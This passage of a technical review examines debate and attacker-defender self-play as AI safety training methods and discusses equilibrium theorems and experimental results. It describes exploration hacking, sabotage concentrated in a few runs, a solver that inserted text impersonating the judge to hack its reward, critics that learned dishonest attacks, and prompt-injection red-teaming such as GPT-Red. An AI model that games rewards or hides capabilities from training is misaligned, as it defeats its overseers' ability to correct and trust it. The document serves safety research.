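| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look reasonable |
| Training can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | Fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table |
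| The main obstacle is exploration hacking | None |
| Exploration hacking has not occurred | None yet, because the necessary techniques do not exist |

At a local equilibrium, neither player can gain from a small change to its policy, while at a global equilibrium, neither can gain by switching to any other available policy.

Rewards in self-play can level off while the players cycle or improve at the same rate, so a plateau is weaker evidence of a local equilibrium than it looks. Buhl and colleagues expect models to approach equilibrium with enough training because training rewards good play, but it rewards only play that is good against the current opponent. The obstacles they list there include local minima and models deliberately manipulating the training process, but not cycling.

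They acknowledge difficulties in the step from local to global equilibrium. Debate is a game that cannot be written out as a table, and a model may know something through experience that it could defend only with an enormous tree of arguments. They call the claim that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. Overall, they conclude that current techniques do not support a strong safety case.

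Even a true equilibrium would limit only the average error rate. If an agent takes 200 actions per run and 1% of all actions are bad, the average is two bad actions per run, but the agent could concentrate them in a few runs. If sabotage requires 50 bad actions, the agent could commit it in up to 4% of runs without exceeding that average. Buhl and colleagues plan to reset the agent's data centre after each run so that errors cannot build up from one run to the next, but they note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

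### Exploration hacking

A model engages in exploration hacking if it deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce that strategy. In debate, a model might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. Suppose the counterargument appears in one debate in a million and each training step uses 1,000 debates. It will appear about once every 1,000 steps, too rarely to have much effect. The reward will level off, and the run will appear to have converged.

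Competition should help here, since the opponent gains by using the counterargument. However, developers often train one network to play both sides. If that network avoids the counterargument in one role, it may also avoid it in the other, and then neither side will exploit the omission. An honest network can have the same blind spot by accident, as KataGo did when neither side of its self-play games attacked large rings of stones.

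Buhl and colleagues call for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model is not passing up large rewards. They suggest training a second model to predict the returns from further exploration, or taking the best of many samples from a trusted model and checking whether the debater does at least as well. They also suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is evidence that it had not held back. This is the trained-exploiter test, but an exploiter that starts as a copy of the debater may hold back in the same way.

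Exploration guarantees are useful only if the reward favours honesty. If the judge has systematic biases, a model that explores more thoroughly will find more ways to exploit them.

### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

When debaters have limited compute, a dishonest one can win by hiding a flaw in its argument where neither side can find it. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is infeasible. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but cannot tell which. If it must choose one to challenge, it will probably choose a true one and lose.

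*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), changes the rules to prevent this. The prover gives an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator only has to give probabilities for the subclaims, and for various combinations of them being true together, without finding the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, about right or too high. The debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches one that a human can judge.

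The rounds count down from $k=d$ to $k=0$. In each round the prover receives

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(z_k-\hat p_k),$$

and the estimator receives the negative of this. Here $\hat p_k$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and $a_k$ is 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value $z_k$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false, based on a random draw from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims. In the last round, human judgement replaces the draw. The number $\rho$, explained below, is normally greater than 1, so later rounds count for more. The prover also receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's initial probability.

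In the example with the prime factors, the estimator runs the quick test and gives the claim "this number is prime" a probability of 0. It then assumes that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each subclaim, that a particular range contains no factor, therefore has a probability of 0.9, but the probability that all ten are true is 0, which agrees with the first estimate. If the prover challenges a 0.9 as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Calling it too high also earns zero on average, so a dishonest prover that cannot locate the false subclaim gains nothing on average by challenging these estimates.

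### Stability and the July 2026 correction

The protocol can also reject a correct argument if its conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$.

Suppose four out of six studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. If exactly one of the four is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then any given study has only a 25% chance of being wrong. But the majority disappears every time, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of its subclaims, as in a mathematical proof, $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims.

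The July 2026 version corrects this definition. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Three researchers, now co-authors, found the error and fixed it by using marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim taken alone. The condition is demanding because it must hold however the errors are correlated. In the drug example, four small individual risks can therefore add up to certain failure.

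The correction affects the safety case because Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch with this protocol in mind, before it was published. The corrected theorem requires stability only for honest provers to win. A dishonest prover still gains nothing from an unstable argument, so the drawback of instability is that the protocol rejects some true answers. A different problem remains, which is that a prover could define a term one way in one branch and another way elsewhere, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice.

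### A leader and a follower

The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (the prover, in prover-estimator debate) commits to a policy and a follower plays its best response. The leader chooses the policy that does best against that response.

In a small zero-sum game where players can randomise freely, going first is no disadvantage, because the value of the game is the same in either order. The order matters when the available policies are restricted. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who must commit to a single action loses every game to an opponent who knows the choice.

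Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the estimator to follow because their proof that it can keep up with the prover works only once the prover's policy is fixed. They construct the estimator by repeatedly consulting that policy, until the prover cannot distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. The construction shows that a good estimator exists, but it cannot serve as a training method because it needs the correct answers.

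They recommend updating the estimator (the follower) several times for each update of the prover (the leader), so that the prover always trains against a strong opponent. If the follower always plays a best response, the leader's result depends only on its own policy. The leader then has a fixed objective again, which removes the cause of cycling. In the $xy$ game with both numbers limited to between −2 and 2, the leader's loss becomes $2|x|$. From $x=1$, steps of 0.1 bring the leader to zero in five steps and keep it within 0.2 afterwards. The follower keeps jumping between −2 and 2, so only the leader's policy is worth keeping. With large networks, the follower will only approximate a best response, and the leader can still get stuck in a local optimum.

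### How close to equilibrium the guarantee requires training to get

The theorem that correct answers win at equilibrium follows from two bounds. Let $s=\rho^{-(d+1)}$, and suppose the prover answers wrongly on a fraction $\gamma$ of questions. Some estimator can hold that prover's average payoff to $(1-\gamma)s+\eta$, where $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more compute. At an equilibrium where neither player can gain more than $\alpha$ by switching, the prover therefore gets at most $(1-\gamma)s+\eta+\alpha$. An honest prover could get at least $(1-2\varepsilon)s$, where $\varepsilon$ allows for occasional questions on which it does not know the answers or its argument is unstable. Switching to honesty must not gain more than $\alpha$, so

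$$\gamma\le 2\varepsilon+\frac{\eta+2\alpha}{s}.$$

If $\eta=\varepsilon s$ and $\alpha<\varepsilon s$, the error rate is below $5\varepsilon$.

These conditions are very strict. If $\rho=4$, as in the drug example, and $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, then $s$ is 1/4,096 and $\alpha$ must be below about 0.0000024, in a game whose payoffs range from −1 to 1. An exploitability of 0.05, which seemed a reasonable threshold for being close to equilibrium in simpler games, would be about 20,000 times too large. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring a difference this small would take more than a billion debates. The compute used by the proof's estimator also grows as $1/\eta^2$, which is about 170 billion here.

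These are worst-case bounds, so a policy that misses them may still be honest. But stable rewards or a failed exploiter in an experiment are not nearly precise enough evidence to show that the theorem applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to tell whether training succeeded. This works only if the estimator is strong, since a dishonest prover can also get a high payoff from a weak one.

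### Debate training with Gemini models

Early work on training debaters assigned them sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used two-answer questions about long texts and had debaters defend the wrong answer half the time. That design can test whether debate helps a judge, but not whether training makes a model choose correct answers, because the debaters do not choose which answer to defend.

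Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI model supplies the reward. They used competition-style mathematics problems because the answers are easy to check, but did not use the correct answers in debate training.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with one set of weights, plays both solver and critic. The solver writes a solution, and the critic argues against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The judge is not trained. When it solved the problems itself, it got about 66% right, slightly more than the solver at the start of training but less than the solver soon afterwards.

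| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, rewarded by the judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 4 | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, rewarded for correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. The estimated 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is overstated because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also differed in both settings and random seeds.

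Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked, but its accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Developers cannot identify the best checkpoint on tasks without known answers, so a method whose results depend little on when training stops is valuable.

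The critic may help partly because judge errors are easy to exploit across many problems. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between results on training problems and new ones when the reward came from the judge than when it came from correct answers. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### Whether the Gemini run reached an equilibrium

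To see whether the two players had stopped learning, Kenton and colleagues played each one against the other's checkpoints from 5% of training earlier and later. The solver kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic kept improving against a fixed solver until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the two showed no clear cycling.

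This is good evidence that learning slowed. Strong cycling would normally make each player keep improving against its opponent's recent checkpoints. But comparing checkpoints 5% of training apart cannot rule out a slow cycle. A gain of one percentage point per 5% of training would be hard to see in noisy results, but could add up to 12 points over the remaining 60%. A cycle that repeats about every 5% of training would also be missed, because the players would be back where they started at each comparison. A matrix covering the whole run, repeated for several runs, would be more informative.

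Even then, cross-play could not show that the final policies are at equilibrium. The direct test would freeze the final solver and train new critics against it with the same judge and word limit. The closest published experiment trained a critic against a frozen solver, but rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, which it was slow to learn. The experiment therefore did not measure how far a critic can learn to lower the solver's reward.

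The policies that training produces depend heavily on the exact rules, including the word limit on critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The earlier balance between the players was therefore not an equilibrium of the game without the limit. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and found stable training at all three lengths, although critics with 150 words sometimes became dominant. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. However, the limit also prevents critics from fully explaining some real errors, which take more than 150 words to explain.

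### An honest solver and a dishonest critic

A game can reward honesty in one player and not in the other. Suppose the judge in a debate about solutions behaves as follows:

| Critique | Accepts a correct solution | Accepts a wrong solution | Solver's gain from being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and factual | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Long and emphatic | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The critic should always write the long critique, even when the solution is correct. The solver should still give a correct solution, because it wins twice as often as a wrong one. At equilibrium, an honest solver faces a dishonest critic, and the judge rejects most correct solutions.

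The solver also learns more slowly. In the softmax model from the fixed-objective analysis, if correct and wrong solutions have probabilities $w_c$ and $w_w$ and the gain from being correct is $\Delta$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_c}{w_w}=2\,w_c\,w_w\,\Delta .$$

Reducing $\Delta$ from 60 to 10 points makes learning take six times as long. If the critic could make the judge reject everything, the solver would learn nothing.

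Something similar happened in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems, with one random seed per protocol and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Debate raised the solver's accuracy to a level between those reached by training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often. When the critic had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge delayed this behaviour but did not prevent it.

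Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems, which the starting model could already judge well. But the critic dominated in their own runs without a word limit, which suggests that the rules matter at least as much. The concurrent experiment used only one seed, so it cannot show how often the same critic would emerge, but always attacking is a natural response to a game that never rewards the critic for agreeing.

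The Gemini critic was not honest either. Late in training, about three quarters of the solutions were correct, so an honest critic would usually have conceded. The trained critic rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Instead, it pointed out skipped steps or complained about ambiguous wording, although the complaints about wording seldom won a majority of the votes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that debate can make a solver more accurate, but not the safety case's stronger claim that both debaters are honest at equilibrium.

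A dishonest critic matters less if a developer deploys only the solver. But Buhl and colleagues also use debates to check the agent's work during deployment, and a critic that makes the judge reject correct work would make those checks much less useful.

### What depends on the starting point and what depends on the rules

The paper on the Qwen experiment distinguishes two kinds of design choice. Prompts and starting weights determine where training begins. The order of turns, the information each player sees and the judge's criteria determine which way training pushes the players. The paper predicts that the effects of the starting point will fade with more training, while these rules will continue to matter.

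The Gemini results mostly fit this expectation. Critics instructed to be honest and critics instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. Kenton and colleagues also instructed some solvers to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and these solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. The word limit, however, completely changed the outcome.

In the one clear exception, which involved a weaker judge, critics that began with an instruction to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. Bluffing already earned a high reward, so training did not select against it. The influence of the starting point therefore faded where it lowered the model's reward and persisted where it did not, as the theory of ties would predict. A prompt is also a mild test of that influence, because a hidden goal that a model has learned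 may be harder to train away.

The weaker judge had no private reasoning and was limited to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, three-turn debate, in which the solver could reply to the critic, worked better than two-turn debate, which worked better than no debate. The solver's accuracy with three turns nearly matched its accuracy with two turns and the stronger judge. However, higher accuracy did not mean more honest arguments. In the two-turn version the critic invented quotations and misrepresented the problem, and in the three-turn version the solver responded with capital letters and accusations.

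### Debate without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper method in 2026 to study the debate game separately from the learning rule. For each problem, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and sometimes 20 replies to each critique. A judge scores every combination. The group then calculates what would happen if each player drew several options at random and used the one that scored best for it. If a player draws $n$ times from $N$ options, the option ranked $k$ from the bottom has probability

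$$\Big(\frac{k}{N}\Big)^n-\Big(\frac{k-1}{N}\Big)^n .$$

With 50 options, the best one has a 2% chance of being selected for $n=1$ and about 18% for $n=10$. Raising $n$ for the solver or the critic shows the effect of optimising that player alone. Since the options are fixed, neither player can cycle.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters, with a weaker judge, on 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, optimising the solver against the judge alone raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic made no clear further difference. Replies by the solver helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

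This suggests that a frozen critic might be enough, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that frozen critics did no better than no critic. The results may differ because reinforcement learning optimises harder than best-of-$n$ selection. A trick that a model uses once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.5% chance of appearing among 50 samples, but reinforcement learning can make it common once it has appeared a few times. A solver in a long training run could therefore learn to exploit a frozen critic in ways that best-of-$n$ selection would rarely show. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method cannot detect tricks that work across many problems, and that its sampling is too noisy to rule out a small benefit from optimising the critic.

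The calculation approximates an equilibrium only among the sampled options, so it does not show what a trained model would find. It is still useful for testing rules before an expensive training run. If optimising the solver already lowers accuracy among 50 sampled solutions, the judge rewards the wrong behaviour, which a better learning rule will not fix.

### Small models or flawed theory

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate itself on multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. They followed the leader-follower design, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

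Neither model learned much. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and its policy barely changed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave them probabilities close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not translate into something gradient-based training can learn, that the cause is structural rather than a matter of scale, and that the agents converge to degenerate strategies. Their data do not support conclusions this strong. The prover barely moved from its starting policy, so it had not converged, and the run cannot show which equilibrium the game would lead to. With 100 iterations and one prover update in every five, the prover received only about 20 updates, each with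 a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The experiment also differed from the game in the theory. The estimator was trained to minimise its error in predicting noisy labels from stronger models, rather than to reduce the prover's reward. The theorem also assumes that some available prover can break a problem into sensible subclaims and answer each correctly, which the sample debate suggests these models could not do. Guan and Hou acknowledge the small models, shallow debates and limited compute among their limitations.

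The models' small size is therefore enough to explain the failure, but the theory may also be at fault. The reward for honesty in prover-estimator debate is $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, which is only 1/64 for $\rho=4$ and $d=2$. Noise in the judge's decisions could easily hide a difference of that size from a capable model too. The Gemini experiment does not settle whether it would, because it used a simpler game with no subclaims or probabilities and trained both roles at the same time.

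An experiment could separate the two explanations by using a model that can already write sensible subclaims and estimate their probabilities well. The researchers would first train the estimator alone until its probabilities were accurate, then train the prover against it for far more than 20 updates. If the prover still did not improve, the size or noise of the reward would be the likely cause. If it improved but an exploiter could still substantially raise or lower the prover's payoff, training would have failed to reach equilibrium. If exploiters could not do this and the answers were still often wrong, the rules or the judge would more likely be at fault.

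## Attacker-defender training: the equilibrium guarantee and the models that training produces

In attacker-defender training, one model writes prompts designed to make another misbehave, and the other learns to respond safely. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the defender misbehave. As with debate, there is a theorem that training gives a safe model if it reaches an equilibrium. This theorem holds much further from equilibrium than the one for debate. The harder problem is that an equilibrium has to hold against every possible attack, and a trained attacker tries only some of them.

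### The safe-defender theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless seed prompt and rewrites it without changing its intent. The defender answers the rewritten prompt, and a classifier judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker wins if the answer is harmful or if the defender refuses a harmless request. The second condition discourages the defender from refusing everything.

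The theorem concerns an idealised version of this game, in which the defender receives a reward between −1 and 1 for each answer and the attacker receives the negative of that reward. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a plain refusal. According to the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent that prompt would reduce the defender's reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other attacker against this defender, so the defender's equilibrium reward must also be −1. But a defender that refused everything would earn 0 against the same attacker. The defender could therefore gain by changing only its own policy, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

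A single flaw would make the defender lose every game in attacker-defender training, because the equilibrium attacker would use it every time, whereas a rare flaw in ordinary self-play has little effect on a policy's results. Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one.

### A defender that randomises

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, and Self-RedTeam's defender did so during training, so the same prompt could get a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. The theorem then fails, as an example with two prompts shows:

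| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the best safe answer | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for an unsafe answer | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends A and the defender always answers it safely. If it received B, the defender would answer unsafely half the time and give the best safe answer the other half, for an average reward of 0. The defender cannot gain by changing its policy, because it never receives B and already earns the highest possible reward on A. The attacker cannot gain by sending B, because the defender averages 0 on both prompts. These policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would sometimes answer B unsafely.

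The example meets all the theorem's stated assumptions about rewards, but the proof does not cover it because the defender would average 0 instead of −1 if the attacker switched to B. Refusing both prompts is also an equilibrium strategy for the defender here, although it gives up the useful answer to B.

With a randomising defender, a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the average reward on every prompt is at least $v$, the value of the game, which is never negative. Let $m$ be the reward for the best safe answer to some prompt and $u$ the probability of an unsafe one. The average reward is at most $(1-u)m-u$, so

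$$u\le\frac{m-v}{1+m}.$$

Since $m$ is at most 1, an equilibrium defender answers any given prompt unsafely at most half the time. The example reaches this limit.

The rewards that Self-RedTeam uses in training mostly avoid the problem. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it refused when it should have. If we ignore the smaller terms for formatting, the best answer to every prompt earns the same maximum reward. A defender that always gave the best answer would earn this maximum against any attacker, so the maximum is the value of the game. At equilibrium, the defender's average reward on every prompt must then equal the maximum, which is possible only if every answer it gives is a best one.

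Classifier errors can bring the problem back. Suppose both amounts are 0.5, and the classifier mistakes every safe answer to one harmless prompt for a refusal. The defender can then earn at most 0 on that prompt, so the prompt has the same role as prompt A. If the attacker could send it every time, the defender would have no incentive to handle harmful prompts well, where a refusal earns 1 and a harmful answer earns −1. In the actual training, the seeds are random, so the attacker also has to send harmful prompts, and the defender keeps learning from those.

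### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use a stricter kind of equilibrium. The defender sees the prompt before answering, so each prompt begins a smaller game of its own, which game theorists call a subgame. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender's policy $\pi_D$ must be a best response in every subgame, including those that begin with prompts the attacker never sends:

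$$\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r_D(x,y)\,]\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

Here $r_D(x,y)$ is the defender's reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The attacker must also do as well as possible given how the defender will answer.

This rules out the equilibrium in the example. Answering B safely every time would earn 1 instead of 0, so answering it unsafely half the time is not a best response. Refusing B is not a best response either.

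Wen and colleagues prove that a subgame-perfect defender never gives an unsafe answer, provided that every prompt has some safe answer that earns at least 0. If the defender gave an unsafe answer with any probability, it could raise its average reward on that prompt by moving that probability to the safe answer. They describe the Self-RedTeam theorem as guaranteeing safety only in expectation, which is right for defenders that randomise, but the original proof covers every prompt if the defender has one fixed answer per prompt.

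The stricter proof does not involve the attacker. The best answer to a prompt is the same whoever sent it, so a defender could in principle learn the best answers from a complete list of prompts. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that the defender's problem in their method, AdvGame, splits into a separate problem for each prompt and does not depend on the attacker.

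This differs sharply from rock-paper-scissors, where the players cycle because the best action changes with the opponent. There would be no reason for a defender to cycle if it stored its answer to each prompt separately, but a neural network might, because training it on one prompt can worsen its answers to others, and the attacker's choices determine which prompts the defender trains on.

The argument also holds only if the prompt reveals whether the request is harmful. In AdvGame, the defender's reward depends on the seed, which the defender does not see. Suppose the attacker can turn both a harmless and a harmful seed into the same ambiguous question. The defender's best answer then depends on how often the question comes from a harmful seed. The attacker can change that frequency in response to the defender, as in a bluffing game, so cycling becomes possible again.

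AdvGame also penalises both models for moving away from their starting policies, which gives the game a unique equilibrium. As with the penalties discussed earlier, this is the equilibrium of a modified game. In AdvGame, any answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability. If the starting model is equally likely to give a certain safe answer or a certain unsafe one, and the judge prefers the safe one with probability $P$, the odds in favour of the safe answer at equilibrium are

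$$\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At the paper's setting of $\beta=0.1$, a judge that prefers the safe answer 90% of the time leaves the unsafe one a probability of less than one in a billion. If the judge prefers the safe answer only 60% of the time, the probability is 1.7%. The penalty therefore matters mainly in borderline cases.

### When the attacker searches only some prompts

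No attacker can try every prompt. If an attacker can produce only a limited set of prompts, both theorems apply only to that set. The defender's answers to all other prompts do not affect either player's reward, so they depend on the starting weights and on how well the training generalises. Liu and colleagues accordingly state their guarantee for a set of permitted attackers. Their attacker sends a single message, for example, so the guarantee does not cover attacks spread over a conversation.

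An approximate equilibrium is still useful for prompts within the set. Suppose neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing alone. The defender's overall reward is then at least $-\epsilon$, because it could switch to refusing everything. Its average reward on any one prompt is at most $\epsilon$ below its overall reward, because the attacker could switch to sending only that prompt. If the best safe answer to a prompt earns 0, the defender answers it unsafely with probability at most $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.05$ this limit is 10%, whereas the same distance from equilibrium in prover-estimator debate could leave no guarantee at all. But if the defender does answer a prompt unsafely 10% of the time, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

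Tests with other attack methods show that current defenders are far from an equilibrium over all prompts. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests:

| Defender | Repeated rewriting | Tree search over rewrites | Gradient-based search | Multi-turn conversation |
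|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4% | 63.8% | 43.9% | 94.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | 31.9% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 89.9% |
| MAGIC | 25.3% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 85.4% |
| DACE | 17.8% | 33.4% | 10.3% | 79.1% |

In the multi-turn column, a request counts as answered if any of ten attack plans works. Every trained model improves on the original, but all remain easy to exploit, especially in multi-turn conversations.

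The training results alone would have suggested that the models approached or reached an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues report that their defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, which they take as a sign that it was approaching the safe equilibrium. Wen and colleagues conclude from a cross-play matrix that their two models gradually reached an equilibrium. Both results involve only attackers from the same training run, so they are compatible with an equilibrium among the prompts those attackers write but provide little evidence about other prompts.

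### Separate networks and different rewards

Self-RedTeam trains one network as both attacker and defender, which saves compute but creates two problems. A Nash equilibrium assumes that each player can change its strategy independently, but two roles that share weights cannot. Training can therefore stop where the two roles' gradients cancel, even though each role would improve if it had its own weights. Paulus and colleagues add that a model capable of writing harmful attacks is unsafe to deploy as the defender, since a user might prompt it to write them.

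AdvGame gives each role its own network. It also uses a non-zero-sum game, because otherwise the attacker would win by getting the defender to write nonsense, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Instead, the attacker gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The proof of the Self-RedTeam theorem does not work for this game, because the attacker no longer tries to minimize the defender's reward. The subgame-perfect argument still works, because it involves only the defender's reward.

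Paulus and colleagues also changed the training method. A judge model compares two answers instead of scoring each one separately, and the training examples come from a running average of each network's recent weights. They tested several versions on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows attack success rates on three fixed collections of harmful prompts:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
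| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

Weight averaging made the largest difference on all three collections, and training the attacker made the smallest. We therefore cannot conclude from Self-RedTeam's higher rates that shared weights or zero-sum rewards were at fault. A fairer comparison is with a version of AdvGame that kept the separate networks and different rewards but used separate scores and a training method closer to Self-RedTeam's. Its rates were 14.9%, 22.3% and 31.7%, lower than Self-RedTeam's on each collection but well above those of the full method.

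These collections do not adapt to the defender. When attack methods could adapt, AdvGame's defender resisted them much better than the original model did. Attack success rates fell from 45% to 7% for repeated rewriting, from 49% to 10% for tree search, and from 62% to 25% for gradient-based search. Gradient-based search often produces unreadable text, which AdvGame is not meant to defend against. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11% of requests when given ten tries at each.

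It is less clear whether the attacker needs to keep learning. In MAGIC's own tests, a defender trained against a frozen attacker answered 12.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But it also complied with only 81% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 94.5% for the full method. On this evidence, training against a learning attacker made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but didn't make it safer on WildJailbreak.

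### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can change only a limited part of this material, but it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the planted instruction, and the defender earns one for ignoring the instruction and completing its original task.

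In preliminary experiments with a smaller defender, the attack success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Steady progress and cycling can both produce this pattern, but a cross-play comparison suggested progress. Later attackers beat nearly all of the defender's checkpoints more often than earlier attackers did, including checkpoints they had not recently trained against. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily and ended higher than when it trained against frozen attackers.

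An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, it found attacks specific to each, and many attacks that worked on one defender failed on the others. A varied set of opponents thus served the same purpose as a league.

For the main run, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a set of past defenders, up to and including GPT-5.5. This used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. OpenAI then added attacks generated by GPT-Red to the training of the next model, GPT-5.6. In one test, it trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half.

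GPT-5.6 is therefore roughly a best response to a pool of attacks, combined with training on many other tasks, and not a defender that trained with its attacker to equilibrium. A fixed pool makes the objective fixed too, so performance on the pool should improve fairly steadily, but the equilibrium theorems don't apply to attacks outside it. Across several releases, the process does resemble a slow game. OpenAI has used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, so each new model learns from attacks developed against its predecessors.

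In one held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked each model in scenarios from a public prompt injection competition. Its success rate fell with each model generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, after the researchers corrected a grading error. On the strongest held-out attacks and on unfamiliar kinds of task, it resisted between about 50% and 89% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues chose some of these attacks for their strength, so the results overstate how often an ordinary attack would work, but they do show that attacks can succeed more than 4% of the time in other tests.

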